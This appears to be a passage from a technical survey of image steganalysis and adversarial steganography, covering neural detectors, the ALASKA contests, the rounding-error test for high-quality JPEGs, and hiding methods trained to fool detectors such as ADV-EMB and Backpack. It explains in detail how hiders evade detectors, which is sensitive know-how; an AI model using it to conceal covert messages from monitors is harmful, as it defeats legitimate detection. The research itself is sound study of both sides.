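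*ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, 2020) tested how reducing resolution in the first layer affects a small network called MixNet-S. It used a contest score on which a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.59. The network scored 0.935 when its first layer kept the full resolution and 0.921 when that layer produced an output only at every second position. Keeping the full-resolution layer but averaging its output down to the same reduced size lowered the score to 0.845, so most of the loss came from the averaging rather than the smaller grid.

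### From fixed filters to SRNet

According to Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, the first convolutional network to come near the rich models appeared in 2015. Qian and colleagues put a fixed 5 by 5 pixel filter in front of the network's learned layers. The filter's centre weight is −1 and the other 24 weights add up to 1, so it subtracts each pixel from a prediction based on its neighbours, much as the rich model does. In a smooth area the result is close to zero, but raising the centre pixel by one step still changes the result by one step. Qian and colleagues found they could not train their network without this filter.

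Xu-Net, published in 2016, also used a single fixed filter and five blocks of learned filters. It added batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers to a standard range and makes training less sensitive to its settings. Ye-Net started from 30 of the rich model's filters and let training adjust them. In 2018 Yedroudj-Net combined 30 such filters with batch normalisation and a limit on large values, which also came from the rich models.

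SRNet, the network from *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images*, dropped the ready-made filters and learns all its weights from a random start. It does no pooling in its first eight layers, so the faint signal reaches the deeper layers at full resolution. Shortcut connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, which helps the training corrections reach the early layers. Learning every filter takes more training data. Chaumont estimates that SRNet needs more than 15,000 pairs of cover and stego images, whereas about 4,000 could be enough for networks with fixed filters.

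The table shows detection errors on BOSSbase for two adaptive hiding methods. The first four rows come from *Yedrouj-Net* (2018). The SRNet row comes from Wizwand's *Image Steganalysis on BOSSBase 1.01 (test)*, a listing of published results, and dates from December 2025.

| Detector | WOW, 0.2 bpp | WOW, 0.4 bpp | S-UNIWARD, 0.2 bpp | S-UNIWARD, 0.4 bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich model with ensemble | 0.365 | 0.255 | 0.366 | 0.247 |
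| Xu-Net | 0.324 | 0.207 | 0.391 | 0.272 |
| Ye-Net | 0.331 | 0.232 | 0.400 | 0.312 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.278 | 0.141 | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| SRNet | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.217 | 0.114 |

At 0.4 bpp, SRNet makes less than half as many errors as the rich model. Its figure for S-UNIWARD is plausible, since the original SRNet paper reported an accuracy of 89.77% (an error of 0.102), and *Pytorch implementation of SRNet* reported 89.43% (an error of 0.106) in a separate run.

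Against S-UNIWARD, the earlier networks Xu-Net and Ye-Net did worse than the rich model, and Yedroudj-Net did better only at the larger payload. But every detector in the comparison had the same limited training set and no map of likely changes. Yousfi (2022), in *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis*, describes Ye-Net as a drastic improvement over Xu-Net, although Xu-Net ranks higher in the table. Differences of a few percentage points between networks may therefore reflect the training data as much as the design. Some of SRNet's lead probably also comes from its training data, since developers usually train it on about 14,000 covers.

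### Deeper networks for JPEG images

Changing a JPEG coefficient alters all 64 pixels of its block, whereas changing a pixel in an uncompressed picture alters only that pixel. Xu (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network to Detect J-UNIWARD*, argued that this makes JPEG hiding a better target for deep networks. Xu used twenty layers, whereas designers had kept their networks for uncompressed pictures to five or six because they feared that a deeper one would memorise the exact positions of the changes in its training images.

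At first, the twenty-layer network made more errors than an eleven-layer one even on its training images, which showed that the training procedure was failing. Shortcut connections solved this. Xu also replaced pooling with learned filters that produce an output at every second position, and these clearly outperformed average and max pooling. The table compares the resulting network with the best feature-based detector of the time on J-UNIWARD, the hardest JPEG method to detect.

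| JPEG quality | Detector | 0.1 bpnzAC | 0.2 bpnzAC | 0.3 bpnzAC | 0.4 bpnzAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Features | 0.360 | 0.232 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| 75 | Xu's network | 0.328 | 0.195 | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| 95 | Features | 0.463 | 0.400 | 0.330 | 0.262 |
| 95 | Xu's network | 0.455 | 0.385 | 0.307 | 0.236 |

The network outperformed the feature-based detector in every test, although only the latter had a map of likely changes. The margin was small at quality 95. At 0.1 bpnzAC, the network learned nothing from random weights, so Xu had to start with a network already trained on a larger payload, which is easier to detect. This kind of pretraining on an easier task became common.

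Xu repeated the test at JPEG quality 75 and 0.4 bits per nonzero AC coefficient (bpnzAC), with more than a million training covers from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Xu's network had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.256 for an earlier network with three convolutional layers. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, a quarter of the area of those in BOSSbase, so each contained less evidence.

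### The first ALASKA contest

In 2018 most published error rates still came from BOSSbase, where every picture had been processed the same way. The organisers of the ALASKA contests doubted that these results would hold for pictures on the internet. Their website, Alaska#2 (2020), raises the same doubt about neural networks, which might have adapted to one set of photographs.

The first contest ran in 2018 and 2019. The organisers supplied about 50,000 raw photographs and a program that turned them into colour JPEGs, varying the sharpening, noise removal, resizing and cropping. A second program hid messages with one of four methods: J-UNIWARD in 40% of the stego images, UED in 30%, and nsF5 (an improved F5) and EBS in 15% each. It also adjusted the payload to the processing, JPEG quality and image size, following the square root law, so that all stego images were about equally hard to detect.

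The organisers ranked entries by the share of stego images missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The Binghamton team won with 25.2%, and Shenzhen University came second with 51.6%. The winners' P_E was 0.145, and they falsely flagged 0.71% of covers at the threshold that caught half the stego images. This was a strong result on varied pictures, but if one image in ten thousand carried a message, about one flag in 143 would be correct at that threshold.

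Yousfi, Butora and colleagues (2019) describe the winning system in *Breaking ALASKA*. For each JPEG quality from 60 to 98, they trained several SRNets on different combinations of the brightness and colour channels. A graphics card of the time could not train SRNet on large pictures, so the team used tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. After its last filters, SRNet averages each grid of outputs to a single number, so a picture of any size gives a list of the same length. The team could therefore run the trained filters on whole pictures and train only a small final classifier on the averages.

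All contestants did poorly on nsF5, a much older method than J-UNIWARD. Yousfi later traced this to the input. Detectors usually decompress a JPEG and give the network pixels, but nsF5 leaves its clearest signs in the counts of the JPEG coefficients. At quality 100 and 0.2 bpnzAC, SRNet had an error of 0.139, whereas a rich model that counts pairs of neighbouring coefficients had 0.042. J-UNIWARD showed the same reversal in JPEGs whose compressor truncated the coefficients instead of rounding them.

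Yousfi's remedy was to add a second, shallow network that works directly on the coefficients. It turns the grid of coefficients into a stack of yes-or-no grids, one marking every 0, another marking every 1 or −1, and so on up to a limit. A filter can then detect a pair such as a 2 beside a 1, and averaging the filter's output over the picture gives the frequency of that pair. Adding this network cut SRNet's error on nsF5 from 0.139 to 0.020. So the rich models had contained information that a powerful network did not recover from pixels on its usual training schedule.

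The networks' advantage elsewhere seems to come from detecting local traces. A rich model sums its counts over the whole picture, so a conspicuous flaw in one block has little effect on the total. Yousfi showed that a network can exploit such a flaw. In some pictures, a few blocks of 8 by 8 pixels supplied most of the evidence.

### The second contest and the pretrained networks

The second contest, in 2020, ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with prizes of $25,000. It used photographs from more than 40 cameras, including phones and tablets. Contestants received 75,000 covers at JPEG qualities of 75, 90 and 95, each with three stego versions made by J-UNIWARD, UERD and J-MiPOD. The average payload was 0.4 bpnzAC, with more in complex pictures than in smooth ones.

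The score was a variant of the AUC. The organisers gave double weight to the area below a detection rate of 40%, then rescaled the total so that a perfect detector would score 1. A detector reaches that part of the curve at its strictest thresholds, so the weighting favoured detectors that could catch some stego images with very few false alarms. It also raised the score for random guessing from 0.5 to about 0.59.

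Nearly all the leading entries used existing networks built to recognise objects. These had already been trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and the contestants trained them further on cover and stego images. Yousfi and colleagues tested several such networks on ALASKA#2 images. The best, from the EfficientNet family, scored 0.939. SRNet, designed for steganalysis, scored 0.893 with its usual training and 0.923 with an improved procedure.

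Surprisingly, practice in recognising dogs and cars helps a network find noise too faint to see. The researchers' explanation is that adaptive methods put their changes in textures, so a detector must know what noise to expect in each kind of texture, and ImageNet contains a huge variety of them. A second test partly supports this. On images from the first contest, with twice as many training covers for each JPEG quality, an EfficientNet had an error of 0.050 on J-UNIWARD, compared with 0.046 for SRNet. Pretraining seems to substitute for steganalysis data and to become less useful as that data becomes plentiful.

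The training procedure mattered at least as much as the choice of network. Developers had always trained SRNet on each cover together with its stego version, because the contrast helps the network find the signal early in training. Dropping this pairing in the later stages raised its score by 0.029, almost twice its remaining gap to the best pretrained network. A contest that compares complete systems can't separate the effect of the training procedure from that of the network.

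Yousfi's team won a prize by combining about a dozen networks. Their entry scored 0.944 on the 1,000 images for which contestants received feedback and 0.932 on the other 4,000, which decided the ranking. Yousfi later improved the pretrained networks further by making their first layers more like SRNet's, with full resolution and no pooling.

### The rounding-error test

The winners of the first contest developed a different test for the two highest JPEG qualities, 99 and 100. The test, which Butora and Fridrich explain in *Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack*, exploits a step that nearly every JPEG program performs and that hiders had overlooked.

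A compressor takes whole-number pixel values, transforms each block into 64 coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. At quality 100 every step size is 1, so the rounding errors spread evenly between −½ and ½, with a variance of 1/12. Decompression reverses the transform, and each pixel comes out as its original whole number plus a weighted sum of the block's 64 rounding errors. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so this sum also has a variance of 1/12. It follows a bell curve because it combines many small independent errors.

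Decompressed pixels therefore cluster around whole numbers, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. A program that displays the picture rounds them and throws the remainders away, but the monitor keeps the remainders. If a hider moves a share β of the coefficients up or down by 1, the variance around the original whole numbers becomes

1/12 + β

With β at 0.05, the variance rises from 0.083 to 0.133. The monitor cannot measure this increase directly, because a pixel that has shifted by 0.6 looks like one that lies 0.4 from the next whole number. But the remainders become more evenly distributed. Remainders close to ½ are about 44% as common as those close to 0 in a cover, and about 75% as common in this stego image.

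A small picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 remainders. If the errors are independent, changing one coefficient in 200 raises the average squared remainder by about seven standard errors. This holds whether the changes fall in textured areas such as gravel or smooth ones such as sky, so the careful placement that protects J-UNIWARD from other detectors is of little use here.

Real pictures deviate somewhat from this model, for example where the sky is so bright that pixels reach the maximum value. Butora and Fridrich therefore trained SRNet on the remainders. The table gives its errors on J-UNIWARD for the better version at each quality, which used the remainders alone at quality 100 and the remainders together with the decompressed picture at quality 99.

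| JPEG quality | Payload | Ordinary SRNet | SRNet with rounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 bpnzAC | 0.117 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.1 bpnzAC | 0.351 | 0.0002 |
| 99 | 0.4 bpnzAC | 0.141 | 0.0006 |
| 99 | 0.1 bpnzAC | 0.399 | 0.022 |

An error of 0.0002 is about two mistakes in 10,000 test images. The network was the same in both columns, so the gain came entirely from the information that ordinary detectors discard. A detector trained only on J-UNIWARD at a small payload could also detect nsF5 and a scattered version of JSteg.

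The test almost stops working at quality 98. The larger step sizes spread the errors in a cover so widely that their remainders are already nearly uniform, and embedding can hardly make them more so. But qualities 99 and 100 are common enough to matter. The ALASKA organisers found that 18% of Flickr JPEGs with standard compression tables used one of them. In *Extending the Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack to Double Compressed Images*, Butora and Fridrich later showed that the test also works on some pictures compressed twice, if the first quality was at least 93 and the second was no lower. A statistical version of the test, called selection-channel-aware reverse JPEG compatibility, reportedly detects hidden data even more reliably.

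On the varied pictures of the first ALASKA contest, the test classified 99% of images correctly at quality 100 and 94% at quality 99. It missed most nsF5 images at quality 99, where nsF5 carried the smallest payloads.

The test also depends on how the compressor does its arithmetic. A detector trained on pictures from one compressor was 99.7% accurate on those but only 75.7% accurate on pictures from another. Training on the output of a third, Python's PIL, kept accuracy above 98% for all five compressors in the comparison. Butora, Bas and Cogranne warn in *Analysis and Mitigation of the False Alarms* that an unfamiliar compressor can widen the rounding errors in pictures that carry no message, so the detector may flag them.

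### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

SRNet is still the detector usually used to test new hiding methods. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it as the only evaluator. The December 2025 results on Wizwand also cover HILL, for which SRNet's error at 0.4 bpp is 0.157. At 0.1 bpp, its errors are 0.264 for WOW, 0.325 for S-UNIWARD and 0.345 for HILL. The corresponding errors of the ordinary rich model were 0.40 or higher. Detectors have improved, but a hider who sends one picture with a small payload still has a good chance of escaping detection.

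Detectors have shown little sign of further progress on these greyscale pictures since SRNet appeared. SRNet's error on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp was about the same in 2025 as in its original paper. Networks may have learned all they can from a few thousand BOSSbase photographs, or researchers may have lost interest in improving results on a familiar benchmark.

Much of the recent work instead targets neural networks that hide a whole picture inside another one. The payload is many times larger than in the standard tests, so detection is easy. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) reports that the spatial rich model from 2012, with a standard classifier, detects all but one of the methods tested with more than 99% accuracy. It detects the exception, one of the earliest methods, 80% of the time.

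*StegGNN* (2026) retrained SRNet on increasing numbers of examples of the paper's own neural hiding method. SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of cover and stego images to exceed 95% accuracy, which the paper presents as an obstacle for a real monitor. It would be an obstacle if the monitor had to collect the pairs from intercepted traffic, but a monitor who has the hiding program can produce them in minutes.

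*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on a dozen such methods, which hid either harmful pictures or harmful text. Detection was nearly perfect when training and test images came from the same source and the same hiding method, but much worse on unfamiliar images. Checking an image took milliseconds, while training a hiding network took up to 153 hours. The constraint on these detectors is therefore now a shortage of training data that resembles the images they will check, rather than computing power.

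## Hiders trained against the detector, 2017 to 2026

Neural networks made detectors more accurate, but also more useful to any hider who had a copy. Developers train a network by computing gradients, which show how its output would respond to a small change in each weight. A hider can compute gradients for the pixels of the input picture in the same way, to find out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would reduce the detector's score.

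Earlier hiders mostly designed their costs by hand and tested them on detectors afterwards. One exception was ASO (adaptive steganography by oracle), which in 2013 took its costs from an ensemble of linear classifiers. *Optimizing Additive Approximations of Non-Additive Distortion Functions*, by Bernard, Bas and colleagues, says convergence problems kept ASO from wider use. From 2017 on, researchers tried three other ways of learning from a detector.

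### Generators and rewards

ASDL-GAN (2017) is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The first network, the generator, takes a cover image and outputs a probability of change for every pixel. A simulator then uses random numbers to change pixels according to these probabilities. The second network, the detector, learns to distinguish the changed images from covers. The generator learns to increase the detector's errors, with a penalty if its probabilities correspond to more or fewer bits than the intended payload.

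After training, the sender converts the generator's probabilities into distortion values and embeds the message with a syndrome-trellis code. According to *STCL* (2025), this reduces steganography to finding a better distortion function.

The random draw makes the generator hard to train. Suppose a pixel goes down with probability 0.1, stays the same with probability 0.8 and goes up with probability 0.1. The simulator draws a number u between 0 and 1, lowers the pixel if u is below 0.1, and raises it if u is above 0.9. If u is 0.09, the pixel goes down, and it would still go down if the first probability increased from 0.10 to 0.11. The gradient is therefore zero, and the generator can't learn from the result.

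ASDL-GAN used an extra network to imitate the draw. UT-GAN, published in 2020, replaced it with a smooth formula. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *Backpack*, give a version that allows different probabilities for the two directions:

b = −½ tanh((p₋ − u)/τ) − ½ tanh((p₋ + p₀ − u)/τ)

Here p₋ is the probability that the pixel goes down and p₀ the probability that it doesn't change. If τ is very small, b is almost always close to −1, 0 or 1, as in a real draw. With τ at 0.02, the pixel in the example changes by −0.73 when p₋ is 0.10 and by −0.88 when p₋ is 0.11. The generator can now learn from this difference, although real pixels can't change by fractions.

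SPAR-RL, from 2021, avoids the smooth formula by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Each action is a change to one pixel. A policy network sets the probability of each change, the program draws whole-number changes from those probabilities, and a detector network determines the reward for each pixel. Changes that make the picture look more like a cover earn a higher reward, and training makes them more likely in similar places.

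Both approaches need a long training run, after which the network can produce costs for a new picture in a single pass. Under some assumptions, a GAN's two networks should reach a state where neither can improve on its own, but Bernard and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve in practice.

### Shifting the costs

Adversarial embedding starts from an existing detector and works on one picture at a time. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, but applying them to a finished stego image would garble the message. To avoid this, *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds the attack into the embedding costs.

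Suppose that raising or lowering a JPEG coefficient by 1 has an embedding cost of 3, and the gradient shows that raising it would reduce the detector's score. The program halves the cost of raising it, to 1.5, and doubles the cost of lowering it, to 6. With λ at 0.5, the probability of raising the coefficient increases from 15% to 31%, and the probability of lowering it falls from 15% to 3%. Embedding the message still requires some changes in the wrong direction, but most changes now work against the detector.

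Unequal costs make hiding less efficient. The coefficient in the example changes 34% of the time instead of 31%, yet carries 1.08 bits instead of 1.20. Tang and colleagues therefore shift as few costs as they can:

1. The program hides the message with ordinary J-UNIWARD costs and runs the detector. If the picture passes, the work is done.
2. If not, the program sets aside a random tenth of the coefficients and hides nine tenths of the message in the others at the ordinary costs.
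3. It computes the gradient for this half-finished picture, shifts the costs of the coefficients it set aside, and hides the rest of the message there.
4. If the detector still flags the picture, the program starts again with two tenths, then three, and so on.

At 0.4 bpnzAC, 19% of pictures passed at the first step, and 90% needed no more than 30% of the costs shifted. The procedure failed on fewer than 0.5% of pictures. The recipient can read the message as usual without knowing which costs the sender shifted.

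The 2018 preprint calls this method AMA. Later papers attack detectors with a method called ADV-EMB and cite the preprint's 2019 journal version, which has the same five authors. The two names almost certainly refer to one method. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the preprint, describes ADV-EMB with the same steps and the same factor of 2.

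### A frozen detector and a retrained one

Tang and colleagues took 500,000 photographs from ImageNet, cropped them to 256 by 256 pixels and saved them as greyscale JPEGs at quality 75. They trained Xu's twenty-layer JPEG network on half of these images, with J-UNIWARD as the hiding method, and gave the hider a copy of the trained network. The hider used the other half as covers.

Against this frozen detector, the attack worked almost perfectly. At 0.4 bpnzAC, the detector missed 18.7% of ordinary J-UNIWARD images but 99.6% of the adversarial ones. Its false-alarm rate was 17.5% in both cases, because the covers were the same. The average of the two errors rose to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. (An average above 50% is possible because Tang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed instead of choosing the best one afterwards.)

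They then trained a new network of the same kind on 150,000 covers and their adversarial versions. Its total error on other adversarial images was 25.8%, compared with 18.7% for a network trained and tested on ordinary J-UNIWARD. So retraining removed most of the hider's advantage. The remaining advantage was equivalent to about 0.1 bpnzAC of payload, because ordinary J-UNIWARD had nearly the same error, 25.3%, at 0.3 bpnzAC.

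The table also includes two detectors that the hider had not attacked. Both use hand-made features, 17,000 in GFR and 8,000 in DCTR.

| Detector | Error on J-UNIWARD | Adversarial images, detector not retrained | Adversarial images, detector retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's network (attacked) | 18.7% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| GFR | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DCTR | 36.3% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

A second detector unknown to the hider would thus have performed only modestly worse. Even this decline is surprising, because early attempts to fool one set of statistics often made a message easier to detect with another. Tang and colleagues suggest that resisting a strong detector also preserves other statistics of the cover to some extent. In a sample of 10,000 images, the distance between covers and stego images, measured on the GFR features, was about a fifth smaller for adversarial images than for J-UNIWARD,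 even though the adversarial images contained slightly more changes.

Two control experiments support this explanation, but only when the program shifts a small share of the costs. When it shifted them in the wrong direction, the retrained detector's error fell to 19.3%, so the benefit comes from the gradient. When it shifted half of the costs in every image, whether necessary or not, the frozen detector still missed 96.2% of the images. But the larger attack left traces that a retrained detector could learn, and that detector's error was only 18.7%, the same as for ordinary J-UNIWARD.

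Predictable positions were even worse for the hider. With three tenths of the costs shifted in every picture, the retrained detector's error was 22.8% if the positions varied from picture to picture and 14.6% if they stayed the same. The detector had learned the fixed positions from the training images, without being given them.

The retrained detector was tested under favourable conditions, because Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the monitor knows the hiding method. A real monitor might know only that his detector had stopped finding anything, or might not even notice that.

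### Five rounds of moves

Tang and colleagues continued the contest for five rounds. In each round, the hider attacked a detector trained on the previous round's images, and the monitor then trained a new detector on the hider's latest images. All figures are for 0.4 bpnzAC.

| Round | Misses when the hider moves last | Total error when the hider moves last | Misses when the detector moves last | Total error when the detector moves last |
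|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 58.5% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 61.2% | 26.2% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 62.3% | 26.1% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 61.3% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 61.5% | 22.9% | 23.2% |

The order of moves matters far more than the number of rounds. The hider could always defeat a detector he had a copy of, even one trained on his previous attack, and the monitor could always recover by retraining. The monitor's error fell slightly, from 25.8% to 23.2%, but after five rounds it was still above the 18.7% for ordinary J-UNIWARD. Five rounds are too few to tell whether it would have kept falling.

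Neither column describes a usable monitor. The retrained detectors flagged about a quarter of innocent pictures, so nearly all their alarms in ordinary traffic would be false. The experiment compares the value of different moves, using small pictures and a fairly large payload.

It also limits each side to answering the other's latest move. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained only on images with a tenth of the costs shifted missed 96.8% of ordinary S-UNIWARD images, while a conventionally trained one missed 24.0%. A hider facing the first detector could go back to the old method. The monitor therefore has to retrain on earlier methods as well as the newest, which makes its task harder than the table suggests.

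### Hiding as a game

If the last move decides each round, a sensible player tries to anticipate it. Game theory calls such a contest zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, as when the hider wants a high detection error and the monitor wants a low one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only his own. Often an equilibrium exists only if the players choose at random, with suitable probabilities.

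An invented example shows why the hider should not always use the least predictable spot. He must make one change, in either a patch of gravel or the sky, and the monitor has time to inspect only one of them. A monitor who inspects the right place finds a change in the gravel 20% of the time and a change in the sky 80% of the time. If the hider always uses the gravel, the monitor will always inspect it and catch him 20% of the time. If the hider uses the sky one time in five, he is caught only 16% of the time, whichever place the monitor inspects. The monitor's best strategy is to inspect the gravel four times in five.

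Adaptive embedding schemes already spread changes over more than one kind of place, but their designers chose the proportions without considering a monitor who can recompute them. Shi and colleagues credit Schöttle and Böhme with pointing out in 2012 that adaptive hiding can be less secure against such a monitor than choosing positions at random. Schöttle and Böhme found the hider's best strategy for a simple case, and later work extended the model to covers with bell-curve noise.

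Shi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to adversarial embedding, using S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp on BOSSbase with the older, five-block Xu-Net as the detector. The hider chooses what share of the costs to shift, and the monitor chooses what share to assume when producing training images. The hider cares only about misses, while the monitor cares about both misses and false alarms. But the hider's choice doesn't affect false alarms, which depend only on the covers and the detector, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game over the total error.

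Each player had 21 possible shares, but the equilibrium involved only two per player. The table gives the total error for these four combinations, calculated from the error and miss rates in the paper.

| | Detector trained with 5% of costs shifted | Detector trained with 6% of costs shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Hider shifts none | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Hider shifts 90% | 37.4% | 18.6% |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the monitor settles on the first detector, the hider shifts 90% of the costs. The monitor then prefers the second detector, against which the hider does better by shifting none, and that leads the monitor back to the first. At the equilibrium, the hider shifts nothing in 77% of pictures and 90% of the costs in the rest, while the monitor uses the first detector 55% of the time. The error is about 29%, compared with 20.9% for ordinary S-UNIWARD against an ordinary detector.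 With a coarser set of shares, the equilibrium error was 30.8%.

The possibility of adversarial embedding raised the monitor's error by 8 to 10 percentage points, even though the hider used it in only a minority of pictures at the finer setting. Tuning the monitor to images with adversarial embedding makes it worse at judging images without it, and vice versa.

These figures depend on which moves the game allows. Shi and colleagues also trained a single detector on a mixture of images in the equilibrium proportions, which the game had not allowed. Against a hider who kept to his equilibrium strategy, it reduced the error from 30.8% to 20.7% with the coarser set of shares, but only from 29.0% to 28.8% with the finer one. The hider had no chance to adapt to this detector. Solving the larger game would have required training a network for each of very many possible mixtures.

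### The min-max protocol

A hider can also play the whole contest in private before he sends anything. This is the idea of the min-max protocol, which *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* develops. The hider starts with ordinary stego images and a detector trained on them. In each round, he looks for a version of each stego image that does well against the toughest of all the detectors so far. If those detectors are f₀ to f_k, and f(s) is the score that detector f gives to image s, he wants to minimise

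max [f₀(s), f₁(s), …, f_k(s)]

The hider then trains a new detector on the resulting images, adds it to the collection and repeats the process. Each new detector represents a monitor who retrains. After many rounds, the hider has already trained against many of the detectors that a real monitor might build in response.

The protocol converges to a good strategy if the set of possible detectors is rich enough and the hider can evade them effectively. The first version used ADV-EMB. At JPEG quality 75 and 0.4 bpnzAC, it raised the error of Xu's JPEG network, which these papers also call Xu-Net, from 7.1% to 20.7% in eight rounds. At quality 95, where J-UNIWARD is harder to detect from the start, the error rose from 23.4% to 49.2% in three rounds. These are the errors of detectors trained on the hider's newest images, so the monitor does worse even though it moves last.

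However, ADV-EMB limited what the protocol could achieve because it attacks only one detector at a time. Bernard and colleagues tested each round's images on every earlier detector and found that the images usually deceived the latest one but the older ones caught them again. A monitor who kept running all his detectors could have exploited this, though he would have had to deal with their combined false alarms.

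### Backpack

Backpack, by the same group, is a replacement for ADV-EMB that can work against several detectors at once. ADV-EMB looks at the gradient once and multiplies or divides each selected cost by a fixed factor. Backpack adjusts all the costs in many small steps:

1. It converts the current costs into probabilities, choosing λ so that the picture always carries the full message.
2. It draws random changes in two forms, whole numbers and a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient.
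3. It finds the detector that rates the smooth version as most suspicious compared with the cover, and moves the costs in the direction that reduces this difference.
4. It repeats these steps, making the approximation sharper as the costs improve.
5. It stops when the version with whole-number changes scores no higher than the original cover on any of the detectors.

The detector that most strongly flags the image may change at each step, so the costs gradually adapt to all the detectors. The smooth approximation has a similar purpose to UT-GAN's. Bernard and colleagues tried both and found that theirs gave a higher error after two rounds, 16.8% versus 14.4%.

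Backpack was tested on BOSSbase images at JPEG quality 75 and a payload of 0.4 bits per nonzero AC coefficient. The hider trained only against Xu-Net, for seven rounds. The table shows the errors of four detectors, each trained on the images it had to judge.

| Detector | J-UNIWARD | ADV-EMB, seven rounds | Backpack, seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu-Net (attacked) | 7.5% | 22.0% | 47.6% |
| SRNet | 6.0% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
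| GFR features | 10.0% | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| DCTR features | 16.2% | 26.7% | 32.9% |

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, retraining had always restored most of the detector's accuracy. Here the hider had anticipated retraining, and a retrained Xu-Net did hardly better than guessing. The monitor therefore needs both new examples and a kind of detector that the hider did not train against.

SRNet, which was never part of the hider's training, had an error of 15.6% on Backpack, a third of Xu-Net's. Its error on J-UNIWARD was 6.0%, so Backpack does improve security in general. But a monitor can use the best detector he has, so the real gain is much smaller than the result for Xu-Net suggests.

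The hider can respond by attacking more kinds of detector. In another run, Bernard and colleagues attacked Xu-Net, SRNet and an EfficientNet together, adding three networks to the collection in every round. At payloads above 0.3 bpnzAC, all three detected the resulting images less reliably than images made with J-UNIWARD.

### When Backpack overshoots

The protocol was less steady on uncompressed pictures. Starting from HILL costs at 0.5 bpp, Backpack raised Xu-Net's error from about 15% to 20% in two rounds, but then the error fell and began to fluctuate. Every existing detector classified Backpack's images as covers, but the images contained new distortions that the next detector could learn. OutGuess's corrections had the same side effect, and Bernard and colleagues remark that most designers of hiding methods know it from experience. In theory the fluctuations should die out over enough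 rounds, but eight were not enough, and more would have taken too much computation.

The learned costs are also less flexible than hand-made ones. With J-UNIWARD, a shorter message is always harder to detect. When Bernard and colleagues used costs that Backpack had optimised for 0.4 bpnzAC to embed messages of 0.1 or 0.2 bpnzAC, the images were easier to detect than J-UNIWARD's. A sender who shortens a message to reduce the risk of detection must therefore optimise the costs again for the new length.

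### JPEG quality 100

At quality 100, the outcome depended on whether the hider knew about the rounding-error test. Bernard and colleagues first ran the protocol at this quality against an ordinary Xu-Net, with a payload of 0.4 bpnzAC. The network's error rose from 16.9% for J-UNIWARD to 26.5% with ADV-EMB and 37.3% with Backpack, which looks like a clear success for the hider.

In the 2022 paper, the researchers gave Xu-Net the rounding errors instead of the picture. At only 0.1 bpnzAC, this detector recognised every cover and missed three of 5,000 J-UNIWARD images. They considered it too accurate to evade at that payload, so they reduced the payload to 0.01 bpnzAC. At that rate, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds a hidden message of at most about 320 bytes.

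At that level, the protocol raised the attacked detector's error from 6.0% to 36.4% in four rounds. SRNet, EfficientNet and GFR, which also received the rounding errors but were not used in the hider's training, became considerably less accurate too.

Backpack brought the attacked detector's error to around 37% in both experiments, but the payload was forty times smaller in the second. A hider who trained only against ordinary networks would not have learned that the rounding-error test could detect his images, and at 0.4 bpnzAC it almost certainly would have detected them. Automated training makes a hider much better at evading the kinds of detector he includes, but it gives him no way to find out which kinds he has left out.

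### The price of anticipation

This training takes a lot of computing. In the run with three kinds of network, Backpack needed an average of 16 minutes per image in the third round, on a high-end graphics card of the time. At that rate, one round over the experiment's 10,000 images would take a single card about 112 days. From the fourth round on, the card's memory could no longer hold all the networks, so the hider attacked only the nine most recent.

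Sixteen minutes is a short wait for a spy with one picture to send. But the spy also needs the detectors from earlier rounds, and training each of them takes thousands of optimised images. A monitor who wants to retrain on the newest method faces the same delay, because he has to produce his examples with the same slow program. This weakens an assumption behind most published detectors, that a monitor with the hiding program can produce as many labelled examples as he likes.

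Networks such as those in UT-GAN and SPAR-RL avoid the delay for each picture because most of the computation happens in advance, during training. A monitor who has a copy of the trained network can therefore also produce examples with little computation.

### Learned hiders in 2025 and 2026

In the search for better costs, *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* has since used language models to define the cost function. The Backpack experiments are a reason to test any such function on several kinds of detector, because images that one network could hardly detect were fairly easy for another to detect.

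Some recent networks that hide one picture inside another are not trained against a detector. *StegGNN*, from 2026, turns the secret picture into a faint pattern that the sender can add to any cover. Its training rewards a stego image that resembles the cover and a recovered picture that resembles the secret. The paper mentions training against an adversary only as a possible improvement.

StegExpose, an older tool for detecting least-significant-bit methods, had an AUC of 0.56 on StegGNN's images, close to guessing. This mainly shows that StegGNN does not hide data in those bits, though the paper counts it as high undetectability.

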